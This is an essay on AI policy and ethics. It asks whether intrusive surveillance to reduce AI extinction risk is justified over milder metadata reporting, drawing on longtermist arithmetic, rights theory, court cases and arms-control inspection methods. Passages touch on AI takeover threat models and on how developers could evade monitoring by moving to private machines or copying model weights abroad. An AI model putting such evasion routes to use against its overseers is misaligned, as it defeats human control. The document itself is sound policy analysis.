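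If reading everything intrudes on all eight billion people, each of them gives up a year of privacy, and their chance of dying that year falls by 1 in 5,000. For someone with 40 years left, that is worth about three days of life. Some people would give up three days to keep officials from reading a year of their work and private questions, and others would not. If only people now alive count, the stakes do not settle whether the intrusion is justified.

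The stakes seem to settle the question if future people count too. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, assuming it can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. On that figure, 0.02 percentage points of existential risk are worth two trillion lives, or 250 for each person now alive, which is more than anyone's privacy is worth.

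Bostrom's conclusion from such figures is more cautious than that of the four-premise argument. He proposes maxipok, the principle that people should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. But he offers it as a "rule of thumb" for impersonal moral action and says there are clearly other moral ends. He also assumes in his sums that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts equally whether or not the person already exists. He mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it hardly matters when humanity dies out, as long as it isn't too soon. Anyone who gives possible people little weight must again compare privacy with about three days of life.

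The estimate of 10¹⁶ lives also fits badly with the risk figures in the example. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stayed at 0.40%, humanity would last about 250 more years on average. With a constant population of eight billion and 80-year lifespans, that amounts to about 25 billion lives. Reducing the risk by 0.02 percentage points for one year would then save about five million expected lives, which is a lot, but 400,000 times fewer than the two trillion implied by the 10¹⁶ estimate. That estimate requires the risk to fall almost to zero later. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this, such as space colonies that would survive a disaster on one planet, but they are much more speculative than the arithmetic.

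Even people who care mostly about the distant future need not put survival above everything else. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok on the grounds that many other ways of improving the long-term future rival reducing existential risk in expected value. If that is right, the size of the future magnifies a safety measure's harms as well as its benefits. A monitoring system that made the whole future one part in 5,000 worse, perhaps by making people slightly less free for as long as humanity lasts, would cancel a year's gain of 0.02 percentage points.

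### Whether the harsher measure is safer

Nobody can measure a difference of 0.02 points in the chance of an event that has never happened. Bostrom accepts that no rigorous method yields precise probabilities for the largest existential risks. He also notes that when someone estimates a risk to be tiny, the chance that the analysis is badly wrong may be much greater than the estimated risk. He warns that risks may be larger than they look for this reason, but the same problem applies equally to estimates of a safety measure's small benefits.

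Suppose officials are 90% sure that reading everything would remove 0.02 points of risk, but there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the situation and it would add 0.2 points. On average, reading everything would then add 0.002 points of risk (0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.02).

Reading everything might add risk by driving dangerous work out of sight. In the example, it removes 0.62 points of risk by monitoring jobs on rented computers. If developers moving to private machines or uncooperative countries reduced that protection by slightly more than 3%, it would lose its advantage over metadata reports. Nobody knows how many would move, but customers with valuable secrets would have a strong reason to.

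*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes strict controls, recognises a similar danger. Its draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The paper warns that a treaty covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent other kinds of AI that fall outside the definition, so it proposes a broader ban that would be harder to evade. Reading the contents of cloud jobs does not make evasion harder in this way, because it only gives officials a closer look at people they can already see.

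The money for surveillance could also be spent on other defences. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that universal surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against a threat such as an engineered disease, because vaccines, drugs and protective equipment can also reduce the danger. Suppose the money needed to read everything could instead buy enough vaccines to cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Metadata reports plus vaccines would then leave a risk of 0.35%, which would be safer than reading everything and would also protect privacy better. The draft treaty's supporters reply that defence may be too slow, or even infeasible, against some weapons. That may be true, but officials would then need to compare the options case by case and could not assume that the most intrusive one is the safest.

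Kevin Macnish would treat surveillance as disproportionate whenever the evidence is too poor to show whether it does more good than harm, because the harms are real and apparent. Thomsen objects that the benefits are just as real, and that always avoiding measures that might do more harm than good would be a very strong form of risk aversion. His objection is especially strong here, since routinely rejecting safety measures whose benefits are uncertain could be fatal if one of them would have worked. But the objection supports acting on the best estimate of each measure's effects, and sometimes that estimate will favour the milder measure.

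### Rights and catastrophe

Some moral theories do not allow governments to weigh rights against expected losses. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. On this view, a government may not violate one person's rights even to prevent several other violations, so expected deaths would not justify a violation either. However, Nozick left open in a footnote whether rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and human extinction surely qualifies.

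Many philosophers who believe in such constraints accept an exception of this kind. They think violating someone's rights is wrong even when it does more good than harm, unless the consequences of respecting those rights would be bad enough. This view is called threshold deontology. Thomsen notes that most just-war theorists think even intentional harm to innocent people may be permissible in extreme conditions.

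The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such threshold is arbitrary. If a government may torture an innocent person to save 10,000 lives, it is hard to explain why it may not do so to save 9,999. One reply is that many useful distinctions have no exact boundary. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't, yet some men are clearly bald.

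For AI policy, it is harder to say what counts towards the threshold. If expected deaths count, a threshold of one million is easy to reach. Based on the present population, a measure reaches it by lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. On Bostrom's estimate of future lives, 1 in 10 billion is enough. The threshold would then hardly restrict anyone who claimed to be preventing extinction. If the threshold instead requires a catastrophe to be likely, neither scheme in the example would qualify, because a catastrophe in any given year is very unlikely under both.

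A more plausible version sets a higher threshold of danger for more serious wrongs. A government could then demand metadata at a level of danger that would not justify reading conversations, and read conversations at a level that would not justify putting cameras in bedrooms. This is close to the trade-off version of the rule, because a greater intrusion needs a stronger justification.

Even when the stakes cross the threshold that permits harming an innocent person, needless harm remains unacceptable. If a government may search one innocent person's home to find a bomb, it still may not search her neighbour's home when it knows that the bomb is in the first home.

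Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) applies the same idea to war. Walzer argues that a state may deliberately attack innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and extraordinarily terrible. He thought Britain's bombing of German cities might have met this standard early in the Second World War, when Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way to strike at Germany. It no longer met the standard once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too. The bombing continued until 1945, and most of the civilians it killed died after the emergency had passed.

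Walzer's exception permits bombing civilians only while there is no other way to fight, so it still requires milder means when they are available. It also requires that the danger be imminent, which makes it a poor basis for permanent AI monitoring. A danger of 0.40% a year could continue for decades, and powers meant for an emergency would become an ordinary part of government.

Strong longtermism, the most ambitious attempt to let high stakes decide what we should do, holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that people should choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, but only if there are "no serious side-constraints" and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Their main examples are charitable donations and career choices, which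 involve nobody's rights. They do not say whether reading everyone's work would violate a serious constraint.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider whether their view could justify atrocities such as the Reign of Terror during the French Revolution. They think it could not, partly because constraints against such acts may be nearly absolute. They add that an alternative almost always exists that achieves a similar amount of long-term good without violating the constraint, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. This is a fairly demanding form of the least-restrictive-means rule, since the alternative only has to be similarly good. Their claim that such alternatives almost always exist is broad but rests on one historical example, and officials would have to check whether it holds for AI.

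Other philosophers reject even the limited appeal to stakes. Andreas Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* argues that we have strong grounds to deny that constraints and personal freedoms become insignificant when enough value is at stake. Another forum post, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, replies that moderate deontology already allows high stakes to override even the most serious constraints. Both can be right about AI monitoring, because a constraint may give way to a large, likely benefit but not to one of 0.02 points.

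Philosophers also disagree about whether small benefits to many people add up. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with moral views that limit such adding. On the strictest of these views, a government must compare one person's privacy with one person's gain in safety, however many people there are. For people now alive, that is again a choice between a year of privacy and about three days of life. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could have had a duty to do so, even though his effect on any other person's chances was tiny. This example is a good reason not to ignore small benefits, but it does not show that they outweigh a burden that falls on just as many people.

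### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Multiplying probabilities by lives gives strange results when the probabilities are extremely small. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it requires such gambles no matter how small the chance is.

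A fanatical theory would leave the trade-off version of the rule with almost no force. Suppose that cameras in every home would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. This would save less than one life on average among the eight billion people now alive. On Bostrom's estimate of the number of future people, it would save a million lives on average, so under a fanatical theory the government would have to install the cameras.

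Fanaticism is hard to reject. Greaves and MacAskill cite an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that starts with a guaranteed benefit and moves through a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of success than the one before but a far larger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up with an almost hopeless gamble for an enormous prize. Someone who refuses the final gamble must refuse some step along the way, and so must hold that no prize, however large, could make up for that slight drop in probability. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the weakest points in their case, but tentatively conclude that it does not defeat the case.

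The invented example is not fanatical, because 1 in 5,000 is too large for critics of monitoring to dismiss. People wear helmets to reduce risks 200 times smaller, such as the chance of about one in a million of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. The objection is stronger if a government has already taken the most effective measures and wants to justify further intrusion with ever smaller gains.

### Who pays for everyone's safety

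A total of 1.6 million expected deaths does not show who bears the burden of preventing them. In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to the idea that a society simply trades some of its liberty for more security. Often a minority loses the liberty while most people gain the security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, few white Americans had reason to fear that the police would detain them as suspected terrorists.

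The comparison only partly applies to AI. Preventing extinction protects the people under suspicion as well as everyone else, so nobody bears a burden solely for other people's safety. But a virologist whose work repeatedly triggers an investigation bears a far greater burden than a person who uses a chatbot for recipes, and both get the same 1-in-5,000 reduction in their chance of dying. A vote would not protect her, because people who use chatbots for recipes greatly outnumber virologists.

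Waldron's *Safety and Security* also criticises what he calls the "pure safety" conception, which treats security as only protection from death and injury. He would include freedom from fear and some assurance that one's safety will last. A count of expected deaths omits these parts of security. The virologist may become less secure in this wider sense even as her chance of dying falls, because she now has to fear the officials who read her work.

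Nozick thought that people who are forbidden to do something only because it might endanger others deserve compensation for the resulting disadvantage. A government could apply this to monitoring by compensating people for the delays, leaks and legal costs its mistakes cause. If the scheme prevents 1.6 million expected deaths a year, these payments would be small compared with the benefit. They would also make officials less likely to disregard other people's privacy.

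### Despotism as an existential risk

The weakest of the four premises is that harsh measures add no comparable risk. An existential catastrophe does not have to kill anyone. Bostrom's example is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change, and he notes that ubiquitous surveillance might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Under maxipok, the danger of despotism therefore counts as well as that of extinction.

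AI could make a despotic regime more durable than past dictatorships, which could lose wars or fail to notice a conspiracy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that better surveillance and lie detection could help authoritarian governments find dissenters. A world government with these tools and no rival states might keep the same constitution for an extremely long time.

Suppose that, compared with metadata reports, reading everything gives a government enough power to add 0.03 points a year to the risk of permanent despotism, and that such despotism would be as bad as extinction.

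| | Metadata reports | Reading everything |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.40% | 0.38% |
| Added yearly chance of permanent despotism | – | 0.03% |
| Total | 0.40% | 0.41% |

The milder measure, metadata reports, is now safer by 0.01 percentage points a year, so the reasoning that required reading everything now rules it out. Raising the stakes doesn't strengthen the case for the harsher measure, because it makes both catastrophes worse. If extinction and despotism would each mean the loss of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, metadata reports would save an expected trillion more lives a year than reading everything.

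The break-even point is 0.02 points, or about a 1% chance of permanent despotism over 50 years. If despotism is only half as bad as extinction, the break-even chance is about 2%. No one can reliably estimate the actual chance, but someone who thinks it is 5% should prefer metadata reports in either case. A defender of reading everything has to explain why the chance is lower.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by the Substack writer thedavidsj, argues that severe control of the world's computing power may well be more dangerous than the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The writer, who says they played a leading role in advising the American government on chip exports, rejects the usual comparison with uranium, which a government can control without monitoring the people who use nuclear power. AI chips are themselves useful for countless purposes, so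 strict control intrudes on everyone's work. The writer spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the dangerous uses while preserving privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

This argument is too pessimistic about verifying simple facts such as the size of a training run, which chip counts can establish without exposing anyone's code. It is more persuasive about reading everything. The writer accepts some export controls and identity checks, so the objection is to severe measures and supports choosing milder ones where possible.

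AI systems can contribute to authoritarian control in democracies too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) studies AI systems used for purposes such as surveillance and predictive policing, and treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can appear under any form of government. It finds that fragmented systems can contribute to such control, as centralised ones do, and that they evade oversight because they are decentralised. The study relies on public information about secretive systems, so it cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that dividing a monitoring scheme among many agencies and companies would not necessarily make it safe.

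*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends strict controls, including tracking researchers. It admits that governments could abuse these measures but argues that doing nothing carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. If a company built an AI far more capable than any human, and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. Preventing the AI from being built would also prevent those people from taking over. The proposal would limit abuse through international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

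The risk of takeover is a strong reason to restrict the most dangerous training runs, but a weaker reason to read everything. If metadata reports prevent most such runs, they also prevent most of the takeovers that might follow. Reading everything would then prevent only a few more, and it gives officials much more power to abuse than metadata does.

Bostrom also replies that a well-meant surveillance system, built carefully in calm times, might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build in a crisis. Designers could require approval from several independent bodies before the system is used, and could limit what officials see to the information they need. He also argues that some added risk of totalitarianism may be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction. All of this is possible, but supporters who argue this way give up the premise that the harsher measure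 adds no comparable risk. They then have to weigh one catastrophe against another, and can no longer win the argument by pointing to extinction alone.

### The strongest case for harsh measures

Defenders of the argument can fairly object that a difference between 0.40% and 0.38% makes their opponents' task too easy. The draft treaty's supporters think milder plans would fail, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. Suppose a mild measure left a 10% risk of extinction and a strict one left 1%. The nine-point difference would amount to 720 million expected deaths. For someone with 40 years left to live, it would be worth more than three and a half years of life.

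The trade-off version would allow very severe measures in that case, as long as they did not create a similar risk of despotism. It would reject the milder measure because it is so much less effective, so nobody would need to cancel the rule.

The proposal makes trade-offs of this kind. Destroying existing AI chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to stop anyone who broke the treaty, but the proposal leaves the chips in place, partly to preserve safe uses of AI. It would use "non-invasive measures" to check that researchers were not doing prohibited work. It also calls monitoring of consumer computers morally undesirable, whether or not such monitoring would work. Its supporters call the package proportionate to the risks. One can dispute that judgement and still accept that they are trying to apply the rule.

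They also have a good argument about timing. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the option of restraining AI. A particular concern is models that can automate AI research, because they could make rapid progress without new training runs. Limits on training would no longer be enough. As the draft treaty's supporters point out, governments would have to control how people use existing models, which is more invasive.

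Better algorithms create the same pressure, because they force any limit on chips to cover ever smaller clusters. The draft treaty would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as the treaty's supporters estimate, that limit would have to drop below a single H100 within three years. To slow this down, the supporters would restrict some AI research, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This would be a heavy burden on those researchers, but it may be milder than monitoring everyone who owns a powerful computer.

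The rule can take account of this if officials compare whole courses of action over time. A fairly strict limit on training now may be the least intrusive way to prevent a catastrophe over the next 20 years, even if a milder measure would be enough this year. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue that governments may need to build a surveillance system before they know of any threat that requires it, since construction would take years and a warning might come only days ahead. His version is more dangerous than a limit on training, because a despot could use the finished system to read private conversations.

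The strongest reply is that a rule which tolerates a preventable extinction is absurd, because nobody would be left to enjoy the privacy it protected. This reply would be decisive if officials knew that humanity would die out unless they read everything, but in that case the trade-off version of the rule would require them to read everything. The rule tolerates only a chance of extinction, as every other policy does. In the example, reading everything still leaves a risk of 0.38% a year, and a government that refused to tolerate any preventable risk would have to destroy the chips as well.

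Small yearly differences add up. Over 50 years, humanity's chance of survival would be about 81.8% with metadata reports and 82.7% with reading everything, leaving despotism aside. Choosing the milder scheme would therefore lose humanity its future in about 1 case in 120. That is a large risk to accept for the sake of privacy, and a legislature could reasonably refuse to accept it. The trade-off version lets it choose to read everything for that reason, provided it has good evidence that the difference is real and that reading everything would not create an equal danger of despotism.

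## How courts and treaties have applied the rule when catastrophe was claimed

Judges have reviewed restrictions that governments defended as protection against revolution, nuclear war, terrorism and a pandemic. Diplomats have had to decide how intrusive inspections for chemical and nuclear weapons may be. None of these dangers closely resembles human extinction through AI, but these decisions are the best evidence of what happens to the least-restrictive-means rule when the stakes are very high.

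### Communist leaders and the hydrogen bomb

In 1948 federal prosecutors charged the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force or to organise a group that advocated it. The prosecutors did not accuse them of attempting a revolution. A jury convicted all eleven, and all but one received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Under earlier cases, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger".

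The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), upheld the convictions by six votes to two. According to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, the appeals judge Learned Hand had asked how long a government that discovers such a conspiracy must wait before acting. Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's test, under which a court decides whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies as much restriction of speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. Like the expected-value argument for AI monitoring, this test lets a large enough evil justify a restriction even if the evil is unlikely.

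Hand's formula includes necessity, but Vinson hardly considered milder measures. He dismissed the argument that the government could safely wait because it was strong enough to put down a rebellion. He thought even a hopeless uprising would do serious damage, and for the same reason he refused to make the chance of a successful revolution the test. His evidence of danger was the party's discipline, its leaders' intentions and international tension. The justices had agreed to hear only constitutional questions, so they did not review whether the evidence supported the jury's verdict.

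The result of such a formula depends heavily on which event counts as the evil. A Communist revolution would have been a disaster but was very unlikely, while a failed uprising was more likely but much less serious. Vinson came close to combining the gravity of the revolution with the probability of the uprising. An AI regulator would make the same mistake by multiplying the deaths from human extinction by the chance that someone misuses a chatbot.

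*Dennis* no longer sets the test for advocacy. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish advocacy of force only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

Ten years after *Brandenburg*, a federal judge heard a case involving a much larger danger. In February 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked the department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of the article were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, arguing that the information was already public, and the government went to court.

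In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren found that a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb contained important concepts missing from public sources. He doubted that it would let anyone build a bomb in a basement but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". People can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law, he wrote, but they cannot undo a nuclear war. Because of this "disparity of risk", he issued a preliminary injunction against publication, the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew.

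Warren did not estimate how likely annihilation was, so in this respect his reasoning was looser than Hand's. But he looked for milder measures. His order covered only the technical passages, which he thought readers did not need to debate nuclear policy. He had also offered both sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer or retired judge.

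The injunction failed because it could not keep the information secret. In a talk archived by MPR (1979), The Progressive's editor said a Milwaukee reporter had spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counts more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts that mentioned at least one of the three concepts the government wanted to protect. The case ended when a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published similar material. The Progressive printed Morland's article that November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009).

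No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, although Parker writes that it still serves as a precedent in disputes over classified information. It would be most relevant to AI if a government sought an order to stop a developer from publishing dangerous model weights. The order would only delay the danger until other developers caught up. Warren thought even a delay could matter, and pointed out that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the Second World War.

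Neither American case offers much support for pervasive monitoring, because in both the government restricted only people it had already identified. A jury had found that the Communist leaders intended to overthrow the government, and The Progressive had announced what it would print.

### Germany's search for sleeper terrorists

After investigators learned that some of the 11 September 2001 attackers had lived in Germany, police across the country began searching for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they act. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a court ordered universities, residents' registration offices and the central register of foreigners to hand over about 5.2 million records. Software picked out men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, were Muslim, and came from a list of mainly Muslim countries. It found 11,004 matches, and the police deleted the other records.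 By 2006 the nationwide search had not led police to any sleepers.

State law allowed such a search only when there was a "present danger". The lower courts had held that the mere possibility of an attack was enough because the damage could be so great. A Moroccan student challenged their decisions, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in his favour by six votes to two in its *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*.

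The judges settled the necessity step in one sentence, saying that no less restrictive means would be equally effective. The equal-effect version of the rule therefore did not protect the student, who won at the balance step. The judges agreed that the state may act on a lower probability when the possible damage is greater, but said the probability must also be in proportion to the intrusion and to the measure's chance of success. Even for the gravest threats, they held, "the requirement of sufficient probability cannot be dispensed with". The general threat of terrorism was not enough, so the police needed specific facts, such as signs that someone was preparing an attack.

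The judges also explained why they had to apply the balance step as well as the necessity step. If the state's duty to protect people overrode the balance step, proportionality would forbid only measures that were useless or needlessly harsh. The equal-effect version of the rule has the same weakness, which is why the trade-off version is preferable.

A "specific danger" exists if the facts make damage sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future. The danger does not have to be imminent, and it can last for years. The judges noted that these searches take so long that they would usually be useless if they began only when an attack was about to happen.

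Justice Haas, dissenting, would have required a lower probability of harm as the possible damage rose. Haas considered the intrusion minor because the state already held the data and software discarded most of the records without anyone looking at them. Haas also argued that searching more people's records does not make the search worse for each person. England's Court of Appeal later reasoned similarly about facial recognition. The majority replied that searching so many people without suspicion can make a whole society afraid to act freely.

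Haas's argument is reasonable for the millions of people whose records the police quickly deleted. It is weaker for the 11,004 people whom the police singled out for further checks largely because of their religion and origin. Haas's approach would also give people little protection against measures to prevent extinction, since no possible damage is greater.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) kept a similar requirement when it reviewed a law on Germany's shared anti-terrorism database. Officials may make extended use of the data to avert a danger only if that danger is sufficiently specific.

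### Keeping everyone's phone and internet records

The European Union's highest court has been more willing to allow surveillance of a whole population. France and Belgium had required phone and internet companies to keep metadata about all their users, including whom they contacted and where they were. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and several other organisations challenged these laws.

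The CJEU (2020), as the court is known, held that even the fight against serious crime cannot justify keeping everyone's data, because most people have no connection with such crime. Protecting national security can justify it, since terrorism and similar threats can destabilise a whole country. The judges attached four main conditions:

- The government must have solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
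- Each order must last no longer than strictly necessary, although the government can renew it.
- The law must protect the data against abuse.
- A court or independent body must be able to check that the threat exists and that the safeguards are in place, and its decision must be binding.

The judges also described a milder measure, under which companies keep data only about people whom objective evidence connects with a threat, or about high-risk places such as airports and railway stations. Governments may also use this targeted retention against serious crime. Under the four conditions, a government facing a grave threat to national security does not have to try targeted retention first.

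In Germany the police needed facts about a specific danger, while the CJEU accepted that a serious threat to a country can by itself justify keeping data about everyone in it. The courts may have differed partly because the German police had compared people's records to pick out suspects, whereas the CJEU's exception concerns data that companies store in case the authorities need it. The exception would therefore be a better precedent for requiring cloud providers to keep billing records than for letting officials read customers' code.

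The time limit is weak because orders can be renewed. The judges said that retention must not become systematic, but they set no maximum number of renewals, so a threat that never ends could justify one order after another. A danger from AI that lasted for decades would make the time limit even harder to maintain. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, found that the national courts interpreted the judgment differently, and argues that France's highest administrative court distorted it.

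### Attendance limits in a pandemic

In autumn 2020 New York's governor limited religious services to 10 people in "red zones", where COVID-19 was most widespread, and to 25 in "orange zones". The Catholic diocese of Brooklyn and Agudath Israel, an Orthodox Jewish organisation, asked the courts to block the limits. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to block them while the case continued (SCOTUSblog, *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Cuomo*, 2020).

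The majority applied strict scrutiny because the rules treated worship worse than business. In a red zone, an acupuncturist could admit any number of people. The majority accepted that slowing the disease was a compelling interest but thought many milder rules were available, such as tying attendance to the size of the building. Of the 26 affected churches, about 14 could seat at least 700 people. The applicants had operated at a quarter or a third of capacity for months without an outbreak, and New York had not shown that milder limits would endanger public health.

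The milder limit of 200 people would probably have prevented fewer infections than the limit of 10. But the majority compared the risk of larger services with risks that New York already accepted in shops and factories. Arkansas had a similar problem in *Holt*, because it already allowed some prisoners quarter-inch beards. A government that wanted to read everyone's AI work would find it harder to defend the plan if it exempted favoured companies that posed the same risk.

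Although the governor had moved the affected areas to a milder category before the ruling, the majority intervened because he could change the zones again without notice and had announced eight sets of changes in under five weeks. In a California case earlier that year, Chief Justice Roberts had deferred to officials because the emergency was new and people knew little about the disease. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in the New York case, wrote that this reason no longer applied and that Roberts's opinion had been mistaken from the start.

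The Court applied strict scrutiny because New York had singled out religion. A monitoring law that treated everyone alike would not trigger it on that ground, so the decision would not automatically protect people from AI monitoring.

### Inspecting a site without learning its secrets

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention contains a clear version of the least-restrictive-means rule. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site, even one the other state has never declared. Inspectors might therefore have to enter a military base or a factory full of secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

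The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires inspectors to work "in the least intrusive manner possible" that still lets them complete their task effectively and on time. Where possible, they must start with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable and use more intrusive ones only when they judge it necessary, though they have to negotiate access to particular places. This is an equal-effect version of the rule, because inspectors do not have to accept a less effective inspection to reduce the intrusion on the host state.

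The host state can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to whether certain chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is innocent, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

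The annex limits an inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, and inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. The host can delay access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. During that time, the host and then the inspectors record the vehicles leaving the site to make it harder to remove evidence by road.

By 2021 inspectors had carried out only routine inspections under the treaty, so nobody knew how well managed access would work against a government determined to hide something.

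The order of inspection would suit AI well. Inspectors could begin with electricity and chip records, then re-run a sample of the training, and ask for code only if the results did not match. But the 108-hour delay would be far too long, because a developer could copy model weights to another country and delete the originals within hours, whereas chemical production leaves behind residues and heavy equipment. AI inspectors would therefore have to monitor a site's network cables as well as its gates.

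### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear disarmament poses a harder version of the same problem. Inspectors must confirm that a warhead is real before a country gets credit for dismantling it, but they must not learn how it works. One approach is an "information barrier", a device that measures the warhead and hides the details from the inspectors. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014) point out that someone could tamper with such a device or use it to spy, and they propose a method that never records the secret measurements.

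The method compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through both, towards an array of detectors. More neutrons pass through some parts of a warhead than others, so an ordinary image would reveal its design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with a "negative" of the image.

Suppose each detector should finish with a count of 5,000, the maximum in the simulations in Glaser (2015). If 1,000 neutrons would reach a detector through a genuine warhead, the host preloads it with 4,000 counts. If 3,000 would reach another detector, the host preloads that one with 2,000. After the test, both show about 5,000. A genuine warhead produces a blank image, from which the inspector learns nothing about its design. If the host has removed material so that 1,300 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector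 shows 5,300. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is only about 70, so the inspector can detect the extra 300.

A dishonest host could load one array to match the reference warhead and another to match a fake. The inspector guards against this by choosing at random which array goes with which object. The host has a 50% chance of avoiding detection once, but a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row.

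As with commitments to training records, the host has to prepare its evidence before the inspector chooses at random. In simulations, Barak and colleagues found that the method could detect the removal of material while revealing nothing about a genuine warhead. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* reported that the team planned five years of work on detectors and trials to address real-world complications.

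The method still requires a reference warhead the inspectors trust, and it cannot reveal warheads the host has hidden. AI inspectors would face the same problem with secret training runs. They also have no equivalent of the reference warhead, because there is no model that everyone accepts as safe. They could check that a developer trained a model as it claimed, but not that the model is harmless.

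### Which safeguards made the difference

| | Evidence of danger | Time limit | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist leaders, 1951 | A group ready to attempt a revolution | Length of the sentence | Eleven people |
| Hydrogen-bomb article, 1979 | Experts' sworn statements | Until trial | One magazine and its readers |
| German search, 2006 | Specific facts required | – | People in 5.2 million records |
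| EU data retention, 2020 | Solid grounds required | Necessary period, renewable | All users |
| New York's limits, 2020 | None that the services had spread the disease | Until the governor changed the zones | Worshippers in the zones |
| Challenge inspection | A stated concern and the information behind it | 84 hours | One site |

The German judges did not require an imminent threat, and the CJEU accepted a foreseeable one. A government defending AI monitoring would therefore not lose under either decision just because the catastrophe was several years away. Walzer's standard for a supreme emergency is stricter about imminence, but he was considering the deliberate killing of civilians.

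Evidence mattered much more. North Rhine-Westphalia lost because its courts had accepted a general threat in place of specific facts, and New York lost partly because it could not show that milder limits would be dangerous. Warren had plenty of evidence but no good way to test it. He considered appointing independent experts but decided they would only add to the opinions he already had. An independent search of the public literature might have shown him how little the injunction could protect.

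Time limits and review work best together. The CJEU's time limit would do little to restrain a government that could renew its orders without convincing an independent body that the threat remained. Review also has to be fast. The Supreme Court acted within two weeks of the diocese's request, while the German student waited more than four years for a ruling. By then, the police had long since deleted most of the records.

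### Dangers that have never happened

All of these institutions could draw on some experience. Terrorists had attacked before, several countries had built hydrogen bombs, and New York could count infections every day. Nobody has seen an AI cause human extinction, so a government would have to rely on tests, smaller accidents and theoretical arguments.

Some AI dangers could still meet the German standard. If tests showed that a particular model could help make a pathogen, and investigators learned that a group was trying to use it for that purpose, those would be specific facts. An estimated 0.4% chance each year that AI destroys humanity looks more like the general threat that the German judges found insufficient. Even if the estimate were correct, it would not connect the danger to any of the millions of people whose work officials wanted to read.

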